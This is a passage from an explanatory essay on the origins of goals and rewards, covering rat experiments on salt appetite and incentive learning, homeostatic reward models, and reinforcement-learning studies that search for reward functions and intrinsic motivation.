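The rats must therefore have learned more than that the lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge think the rats remembered that a salty taste followed it, and that their brains recalculated the lever's value from this memory and their present need. The two researchers use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). If we leave out later events, the lever's value is r + log κ, where r is the value learned in the past and κ stands for the animal's state. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the value stays at r. If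 r is −2 and κ rises to 20, the value becomes about +1. The formula doesn't explain why κ would rise for the salt lever and not for the other two, but the memory of the taste does.

Chewing the lever didn't bring salt, so it wasn't a means of getting any. Outside the laboratory, though, approaching signs of salt often leads an animal to it. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

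*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the website LessWrong, proposes that rats have an inborn circuit that makes salt rewarding when they are short of it. Since a lack of salt can kill, an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first. On this account, the new want came from a memory, a change in the body and an inherited link between the two.

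A critic could say that the rat's body had been regulating its sodium all along, so wanting salt was only a new subgoal of an old goal. This is fair if we use "goal" in the broad sense, though the rats didn't need to know that salt would restore their sodium. The want came from the circuit, even if it may serve the old goal.

### When a rat has to taste first

In other experiments, rats seem not to know what would satisfy a new need. The LessWrong essay describes hungry rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. Researchers later disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty. Sugar water is much better for thirst than pellets, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

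Some other rats had already received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, in sessions without a lever or chain. In the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. An animal learns how good something is in a certain state by experiencing it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) call this process incentive learning in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*.

The experiment relies on a distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) explains that goal-directed actions depend on what an animal has learned about their consequences, while habits depend on a learned link between a situation and a response. Researchers can test whether an action is goal-directed or habitual.

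1. They train a rat to press a lever for food.
2. They make the food less valuable to the rat, for example by giving it the food together with a drug that makes it sick.
3. They let the rat press the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.
4. If the rat presses less than rats that still value the food, its pressing is goal-directed. If it presses just as much, its pressing is probably a habit.

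Rigoli notes that rats tend to pass this test after short training and fail it after long training. The test is stricter than the broad definition of a goal. *E. coli* would fail it, since it swims towards some chemicals that are no use to it.

Because of incentive learning, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food when it is full is not necessarily acting from habit. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were full. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. They may have been pursuing food whose value they misjudged, because they had only ever eaten it when hungry. When pressing brought food again, the full rats soon stopped.

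People can make the same mistake. The essay retells Anthony Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. Until then, he had been pursuing something he no longer liked.

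It isn't clear why the salt-deprived rats needed no such experience. Robinson and Berridge think the lever's role as a cue made the difference. On their view, a bodily state can change the value of a cue at once, but when an action is guided by memories of how good its outcome was, a new memory is needed. The LessWrong essay suggests that time matters more. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. In the thirst experiment, the rats had to press, walk to the drink and open a flap before they got anything.

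Balleine's rats provide some evidence for the second explanation. When they were full, they still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap in front of the food. Being full immediately affected the last step but not the first. A later experiment also found that incentive learning had a bigger effect on actions further from the outcome. But the flap may have acted as a cue for food, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

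Incentive learning isn't the source of the rat's first wants under either explanation. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns how good the drink is in that state, but this learning doesn't make the drink good. Something in the rat must already respond differently to sugar water when the rat is thirsty.

### Animals have no scoreboard

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent learns from the results of its actions. In its usual models, the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. A rule called the reward function assigns these numbers to outcomes. The agent learns to act in ways that bring the most reward over time.

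When a computer learns to play Ms. Pac-Man, the reward is the points it scores. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing outside an animal awards it points. A rat receives only sensations, such as a salty taste, and its brain has to determine how good they are. They call this the reward paradox.

One could keep the usual model by treating the rat's body as part of its surroundings. The reward function would then give salt one value when the rat's sodium is low and another when it is normal. Juechems and Summerfield think this approach is harder to defend for people. A hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous about an exam, and it is odd to describe a person's principles as part of her surroundings. They add that a meal stays in the body and changes what the animal needs next, whereas points in a game disappear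 once the agent has learned from them.

These are good reasons to put the reward function inside the animal, but they don't explain why the animal has one reward function rather than another. A rat could have had an internal reward function that made strong salt disgusting in every state.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Juechems and Summerfield favour a model that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014. In this model, an animal has set points for quantities such as food and water, much like Powers's reference signals. An outcome is rewarding if it brings the animal closer to its set points and punishing if it takes the animal further away.

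In a simplified version, suppose an animal's food reserves are at level h, its set point is 10, and its need is the squared distance between them, (10 − h)². The reward for a meal is the need before it minus the need after it. For a meal that adds 2 units, this is

(10 − h)² − (8 − h)² = 4(9 − h)

| Level before the meal | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
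| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth less as the animal fills up. At level 9 the meal is worth nothing, because the animal ends up as far above its set point as it was below, and at level 10 the meal does harm.

In this model, an animal can't collect endless reward by starving itself and then eating, because reward only measures progress towards the set point. Three meals that raise its reserves from 4 to 10 give a total reward of 36, but letting the reserves fall back to 4 subtracts 36.

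The model can also combine needs. Suppose food and water are both at 4, with set points of 10, and the total need is the sum of the squared distances from those set points. One unit of each reduces the total need from 72 to 50, a reward of 22. Two units of food reduce it only to 52, a reward of 20, so the animal does better with some of each.

The model explains why the same salt can be good or bad for a rat. Strong salt pushes a rat with enough sodium past its set point, but brings a rat with too little closer to it. The rats approached the lever before any salt had reached their mouths or blood, though, so they must have had some way to predict what it would do for them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the model to salt by combining the taste of sodium with the animal's need for it. If rats inherit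 the link between the taste and the need, they don't have to learn it.

Taste can also be rewarding when it meets no need. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and animals continue to eat after someone has put food directly into their stomachs. Findings like these helped discredit a theory from the 1940s that all motivation came from reducing bodily needs. A defender of the newer model could say that animals find saccharin rewarding because sweetness usually predicts nourishment. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people and animals do some things just because they like them.

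### Where set points come from

Keramati and Gutkin's model explains why an animal with a particular set point wants food, but it takes the set point as given. We also need to know why the animal has that set point. Suppose its set point for food were 3 instead of 10. At level 4, the 2-unit meal that was worth 20 would now be worth 1 − 9 = −8, so the animal would refuse it. It might well starve while following the model perfectly.

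Juechems and Summerfield think we can safely assume that set points for food and water are innate. If so, natural selection can explain them, since animals with a set point of 3 would have left fewer descendants. A set point needn't be a number stored in the brain, just as the kidneys needn't store the figure of 90% water.

People also want to climb mountains and become lawyers, and nobody inherits a set point for either. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn new set points. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge whether studying or going out with friends brings her closer to that goal. They also cite a finding that New York taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more. The drivers seem to treat that amount as a set point.

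In one of Juechems's experiments, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. They often chose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the front of the brain reflected how much each choice reduced the imbalance. This shows that people can work towards a balance between two quantities. But balance earned them money, so the experiment doesn't show how people acquire a set point when nobody pays them for it.

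Juechems and Summerfield admit that their explanation becomes circular here. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect. But if reward is progress towards a goal, expected reward can't explain why they chose that goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that needs may lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones. They also think friends and advertising influence which goals people choose, and that the choice is probably partly arbitrary, but they say they don't know how people make it.

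O'Reilly (2020), in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, is more confident that biological needs ultimately drive people's goals, and he counts social connection among those needs. But he also observes that people find it hard to abandon a goal they are already pursuing, even if they no longer value the result much. Someone may finish a television series mainly because she started it. Like Kate the surgeon, she may keep pursuing a goal after the need that led to it has gone.

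### Feelings as the source of value

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav argues that psychologists know a good deal about how people pursue goals but much less about what selects those goals. He calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head who makes the decisions. To solve it, he proposes that feelings are the only kind of value that drives people's deliberate and impulsive actions.

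Suppose a researcher is writing a grant application. She can imagine winning the grant, missing the deadline, reading a new email and eating lunch, and each thought comes with a good or bad feeling, though not necessarily a strong one. These feelings push her to make the good outcomes more likely and the bad ones less likely, and they push harder when an outcome seems more vivid or probable. She keeps writing while the thought of missing the deadline bothers her most, and stops for lunch when hunger bothers her more. On Shenhav's view, having a goal is just being under the influence of these feelings, so no separate part of her mind has to rank her goals.

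This also explains why a volunteer in an experiment, asked to choose between sushi and tacos, answers instead of walking out. Most models of choice explain only which food she chooses. Shenhav thinks she also anticipates how it would feel to do the task badly.

Addiction is a difficult case. Rigoli describes a theory that separates wanting from liking. On this theory, a person in the late stages of addiction may crave a drug intensely but hardly enjoy it. Shenhav can reply that the person expects to feel worse if the craving goes unsatisfied. That may be right, but if some expected feeling can explain any action, the hypothesis risks being compatible with any behavior. The hypothesis is easier to test where it predicts that people's reported feelings will forecast their choices better than the objective size of a reward does, and Shenhav cites several studies that support this prediction.

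The salt experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that a feeling drew the rats to the salt lever. Most of the rats showed facial signs of pleasure at the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. But these signs appeared towards the end of each presentation, after the rats had already approached. The same change in the brain could instead have produced both the approach and the pleasure.

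Shenhav claims to solve the puzzle of where goals come from. His hypothesis explains how feelings select among goals, and offers an answer to why the researcher's goal changes from writing to lunch. But it doesn't explain the first good and bad feelings, such as why hunger feels bad to her. Hume's man reached the same point when he couldn't say why he hated pain. Shenhav lists as open questions how feelings become attached to outcomes, how far evolution shapes this, and whether people try to maximise good feelings or keep them at a set point.

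### Learning what to find rewarding

Rigoli asks how people acquire new final ends. He distinguishes innate incentives, such as food and pain, from acquired ones, which start neutral and become attractive or unpleasant through learning.

To show that an animal has acquired a new end, researchers must rule out that it is still pursuing the old one. If a light always comes on before food, a rat will later press a lever just to turn on the light, but it may do so because it expects food. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues tested this by giving rats the food together with a drug that made them sick. The rats still pressed the lever for the light, although they no longer had reason to want the food, so the light seems to have become rewarding in itself.

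An animal can also value a cue partly as a means. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After he made the food less valuable, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that a cue's value can depend less on the original reward the further the cue is from it. This is plausible, but Rescorla measured automatic responses to the tone. Nobody has yet shown that animals will work for such a tone after the food has lost its value.

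Rigoli thinks something similar could give people abstract ends. A person might win approval for wearing traditional clothes, attending religious services and deferring to her parents, and come to value each for its own sake. Her brain might then detect what they have in common and treat "respecting tradition" as an end in itself. Rigoli acknowledges that this is speculation.

This kind of learning can't explain the first reward. In the rule new V = V + α(R − V), the light gains value only if R, the value of the food, isn't zero. If nothing were good or bad to the rat at the start, every V would stay at zero however many pairings it experienced. In Hale's terms, the explanation is transmissive, because the light becomes rewarding by being paired with something that already is. Rigoli accepts this and traces innate incentives to evolution.

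He thinks these incentives go beyond food and safety. In every culture studied, very young children seek closeness to adults, help other people, and explore new things even when exploring brings no other benefit. This makes an inherited need for other people a less arbitrary explanation for the driver's wish to hear her daughter's concert.

People also adopt ends from one another, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. A child may start to care about football because her father does. Rigoli suggests that the tendency to copy others' ends evolved because it helps people learn from one another and cooperate. Imitation can explain why the child cares about football rather than chess. Her father may have copied his love of football from his own father, much as Anne and her neighbours pass on a bag of sugar, but somebody must have come to love football without copying anyone.

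## Simulated animals, and the choice of their rewards

In most computer models of behaviour, a programmer supplies the first goal, so nobody has to ask where it came from. The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell complained about this in 1982 in *Where do goals come from?* The planning programs of the time did nothing until someone gave them a goal, then looked for a plan and went back to doing nothing whether or not they found one. A program working out how to stack blocks would carry on even if something threatened it.

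Carbonell wanted models of the mind to include a part that monitors the body and its surroundings, and interrupts when the agent is getting hungry or is in danger. He sorted goals by whether they serve other goals or come from bodily drives, life in a group, enjoyment or deliberate reasoning, as when someone chooses a career. He criticised the earlier theorists Schank and Abelson for leaving the sources of some goals as a "black box", without explaining how they worked, but he suggested doing the same with hunger, thirst and self-preservation. His account can therefore be used to predict when an agent will want to eat, but it doesn't explain why the agent has hunger at all.

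In reinforcement learning, the modeller writes down a reward function instead of a goal. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the future reward that each action will bring in each situation. After every action, the agent updates its estimate:

new Q = Q + α(r + γ × best next Q − Q)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, α is again the speed of learning, and "best next Q" is its highest estimate for anything it could do next. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less. Suppose a simulated rat finds food at the end of a corridor. At first, only its estimate for eating rises. On its next pass, its estimate for the step before eating rises too, and on later passes the estimates for earlier steps rise in turn. The rule works for any r, so it can't explain why food is rewarding.

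### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed letting a computer search for the reward function.

1. The researchers choose a type of learner, a set of environments and a fitness function, F, which gives a score to a whole lifetime.
2. They list the reward functions that the learner could have.
3. For each one, they simulate many lifetimes in different environments. The learner tries to get as much reward as it can, and F scores the result.
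4. They keep the reward function with the highest average score.

In symbols, with h for the lifetime of an agent that learns from r,

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

E means the average over environments and chance events, and "argmax" picks the r that makes this average largest. The agent learns only from r and never receives its F score.

In one experiment, the simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions differed between lifetimes. Eating stopped the animal's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, and after each drink the animal had a one in ten chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

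The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04, although F gives no credit for water. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, animals drank so often that they ate too little.

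In another experiment, the food was in two boxes. An animal had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded eating, but it also penalized a hungry animal less when a box was half open (−0.01) than when it was fully open or closed (−0.05). Animals with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while animals rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes was useful.

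This resembles play. Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated if an animal does it for its own sake. In a 1950 paper, Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that natural selection could have made play and exploration directly rewarding because they help animals later. On their view, play differs from eating or sex only in degree. Sex is more closely connected to leaving descendants than childhood play is, but both only make descendants more likely.

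The 2010 paper adds an experiment with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the closed ends of three corridors. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square. When it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird plans its route using a model it builds from experience, but the model's only input is what the bird can observe now. The model therefore can't take into account which corridors the bird has just checked, and it predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

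The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earned 0.5, and after 100 steps it earned 0.99. The researchers averaged the results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
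|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for worms typically found one and then got stuck. The bird with the best mixture of rewards kept checking all the corridors and found a worm about every 24 steps.

### Why the best reward was not fitness

The best reward function could not have scored lower than fitness itself, because the candidates included rewards based on fitness. The informative results are the size and cause of the difference.

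One cause was lack of time. An animal rewarded only for eating can't learn anything until it eats, and then the value of food has to spread back, step by step, to the actions that led to it. In the thirst experiment, it had to spread from the food back to the water. A penalty for thirst teaches the animal to drink without this delay. Singh and colleagues say that an animal that learned perfectly in an unchanging world would eventually do as well with a simple reward for fitness, but the animals with boxes didn't live that long.

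The bird's problem was instead that its model of the world left out something it needed to know, so more time wouldn't have helped. The reward for novelty made up for this by keeping the bird moving.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about people. If people fully understood the causes of everything, they would leave the most descendants by wanting only that. Since they don't, they leave more if they also value things like eating and sex. A rat rewarded only by having pups would get no feedback from the meals it ate before its first litter.

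This is a good explanation of why fitness might be a poor thing for an animal to want. The experiments show that selection for fitness can favour curiosity, but they give only limited support to the explanation as a history of real animals. The researchers chose what the rewards could depend on, and included novelty because they expected it to help. In the box experiment, they set how quickly boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. They also tested a list of reward functions instead of simulating mutation and inheritance.

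### Whether anyone has to choose F

An animal in the thirst experiment drinks partly because it can't eat while thirsty, but also because thirst is bad for it in itself. Thirst is bad for it because reward functions with a small penalty for thirst scored higher on F. This explains where the animal's aversion came from, but it doesn't give the animal a further goal of scoring highly on F. The animal has no access to its score and would behave the same way if nobody calculated it.

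The reward function only specifies how good or bad each outcome is for the animal. Calling reward the animal's top goal, and saying that it drinks to get reward, therefore adds nothing to saying that it drinks because thirst is bad for it.

So the model separates an agent's goals from the process that gave it those goals. However, Singh and colleagues still had to choose F, and they gave points for eating, which their later paper describes as a stand-in for reproductive success. A critic could say that the animal's goals therefore came from the researchers' goals, and that the regress continues with them.

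That is true of how these experiments came about, but the search itself needs only a score. If a typing error had made the program count steps north instead of meals, the search would have produced animals that liked going north, though nobody wanted such animals. The result doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, just as a thermostat's setting doesn't when a book falls on its dial.

Natural selection has no counterpart to the choice of F, because nobody scores animals and then decides which to keep. Animals that leave more descendants become more common simply by leaving them. An inherited liking for going north could become common through selection only by leading to more descendants. Biologists can calculate an animal's fitness, but the calculation describes what happens and doesn't cause it.

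The formula also idealises selection in other ways. It picks the best reward function on the list, whereas selection can only favour variants that exist. The researchers fixed the range of environments in advance, but real environments change, partly because of what animals do in them. Singh and colleagues say their argument requires only that some reward functions be better than others, not that any be perfect.

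A modeller could leave out F. She could let simulated animals copy themselves when they had stored enough food and die when they ran out. Copying would occasionally introduce errors into their reward functions. Reward functions that led to more copying would become common without anyone scoring them. She would still have to decide where food grows and how much of it copying uses, but these are facts about the simulated world, not goals for the animals.

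### Agents that form or choose their own goals

The search gives each simulated animal a reward function that stays the same for life. Other models try to explain how an agent could acquire goals during its life. An early one comes from Matthias Rolf and Minoru Asada, who also called their 2014 paper *Where do goals come from?* They regard a goal as a simplified description of what an agent finds rewarding. On their account, the agent works out two things: a target from its current situation, and what its own action brings about. Its reward is then

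reward = −(target − outcome)² + other terms

The other terms depend only on the situation or only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that this form can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as we like.

One test of the idea used a simulated arm with three joints. The arm's reward depended on how much visually interesting content fitted into one region of an image, so an image with the hand close to an object scored higher than one with the two far apart. The program had no instruction to reach for the object. By the end of training, its target represented the object's position, its outcome represented the hand's position, and the hand touched the object every time.

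This is an example of a specific goal arising from a vaguer preference. But the researchers gave the program its reward for visual interest from the start. They also gave it the coordinates of the object and the hand, and a learning method already designed to match outcomes to targets.

The proof shows less about goals than it may seem to. Suppose an agent sees a positive number c, chooses a number a between 0 and 10, and gets a reward of c × a. It should always choose 10. But

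ca = −½(c − a)² + ½c² + ½a²

so we can also describe it as having the target of matching a to c, with a bonus for choosing large numbers. The bonus overrides the target, and the agent makes no attempt to match the numbers. Rolf and Asada try to keep the other terms as small as possible, which helps, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the agent pursues the target.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) focus more on how people choose between possible goals. They point out that goals affect every part of learning. A skier looking for her friends and another trying to win a slalom race see the same slope, but they notice different things, consider different movements and find different results rewarding. A good model of learning therefore has to explain how people select their goals.

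One proposal is that people choose goals much as they choose anything else, by estimating their value. Someone might decide to become a doctor because she expects a good salary, because a parent is a doctor, because she enjoys getting better at biology, or for no particular reason. There is evidence for several of these influences. For example, people tend to choose harder tasks as they improve at easier ones, and often prefer activities where they are making progress to ones where they simply succeed.

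One set of experiments supports O'Reilly's point that people are slow to drop a goal. Participants planned a route to one of two equally distant targets and were then moved closer to the other. Switching would have been quicker, but most continued towards the original target.

Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory is circular in the same way as Juechems and Summerfield's, since goals determine rewards and rewards determine goals. They think the circle may be real and could explain how people develop lasting interests and why addicts keep seeking drugs. It could well explain how an interest grows once a person has it, but something still has to start the circle. Molinaro and Collins connect some goals to innate set points for bodily needs, but they still have to take these set points as given, along with people's tendencies to copy others and to enjoy making progress.

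### What a reward function can express

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask what it means to give an agent a particular reward function. They compare reward functions to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form (syntax) but not in meaning (semantics). Similarly, two reward functions can contain different numbers and express the same preferences. On this account, a reward function expresses a ranking of policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

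The box experiment illustrates how an animal's reward function can affect how well it learns as well as what it prefers. Giving an animal 1 for being full and 0 for being hungry expresses the same preference as giving it 0.7 and −0.005, since both favour policies that lead to more eating. But a learner that starts with estimates near zero will explore more if the reward for hunger is negative, because the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why rewards of 0 for hunger did badly.

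A reward function can't express some preferences if each reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and chooses left or right in each. We want it to make the same choice in both rooms, and don't mind which. Let x be the reward for its choice in the first room and y the reward in the second. The two acceptable policies are worth x(left) + y(left) and x(right) + y(right). The unacceptable ones are worth x(left) + y(right) and x(right) + y(left). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. Weighting later rewards less doesn't change this. The reward would have to depend on what the agent did in the previous room, much as the bird's reward for novelty depended on its past.

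Rewarding a subgoal can also change what the agent prefers. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and tries to stay motivated by improving on the previous day's time. If she is rewarded for improvements but not penalised for setbacks, her best policy is to alternate slow and fast days forever. To keep her original goal, she has to mind getting slower as much as she likes getting faster.

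Abel and Ho take the ranking of policies as given and ask how a reward function could express it. They don't try to explain where an agent's preferences come from.

### What behaviour reveals about top goals

Many different goals require the same subgoals. Carbonell's example is a steady income, which helps with anything that costs money. If we know only that a woman saves part of her salary every month, we can't tell whether she wants to buy a house, open a restaurant or retire early.

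Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probabilities of competing explanations, makes this precise. For two possible goals, A and B,

odds of A against B after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour if A) / P(behaviour if B)

Suppose we think she is equally likely to want a house or a restaurant, and that she would save with probability 0.9 in either case. After we see her saving, the odds are still even. She then takes a course in running a kitchen, which we think has a probability of 0.5 if she wants a restaurant and 0.05 if she wants a house. The odds are now ten to one in favour of the restaurant.

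Seeing more of the same behaviour doesn't help us tell two goals apart if both predict it equally well. We should also expect to see a lot of such behaviour, because agents most often pursue the subgoals that serve the most goals. Money is especially uninformative, since people can exchange it for so many things. We learn more about someone from their kitchen knives, which have fewer uses. We can also learn from what people give up. Someone who turns down a cheap house they would have liked probably isn't saving for one.

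The same problem arises with the simulated animals. Suppose one animal dislikes thirst and another cares only about eating, but has lived long enough to learn that it has to drink first. Both walk back and forth between the food and the water, so an observer couldn't tell from the second animal's route that drinking is only a subgoal for it. If we removed the food permanently, the animal that cares only about eating would eventually learn that drinking no longer leads to food, and would lose its reason to drink. The other would keep drinking, because thirst would still be unpleasant. Removing the food is like the experiments in which researchers make food less valuable to a rat and see whether it still presses the lever.

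Such tests can show that one goal doesn't depend on another, but not that it is a top goal, because it may serve something the researchers haven't thought of changing. Even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, many reward functions would fit its behaviour equally well.

### One top goal, several, or goals that change

Anyone who models an agent has to decide whether to give it one fixed top goal, several, or goals that change. The agent's behaviour over a short period will often fit all three.

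An animal can change what it pursues without any change in its reward function. In the thirst experiment, the animal heads for water at one moment and food at the next because its state changes. The same may be true of the rats that suddenly wanted salt. A new pursuit is therefore weak evidence of a new top goal.

A fixed reward function also doesn't have to mean a single top goal. The animals in the thirst experiment wanted both to eat and to avoid thirst, and the reward function determined how much each mattered. Adding these goals together assumes that enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Abel and Ho list alternatives in which the agent satisfies its goals in a strict order of priority, or pursues one while keeping another within limits. We could try to distinguish these arrangements by offering an animal more and more food to stay thirsty. If it accepts at some point, avoiding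 thirst doesn't have absolute priority. If it always refuses, either avoiding thirst comes first or the offers were too small.

If goals change, the model also needs a rule for how they change, and that rule must itself be explained. Suppose Kate the surgeon would keep operating even if her earlier reasons for choosing surgery disappeared. The modeller could say that she has acquired a new top goal, or that her reward function had always included a liking for surgery, which she discovered only when she tried it. As with the inherited needs in Powers's theory, the second explanation is informative only if the modeller can say beforehand what she will come to like.
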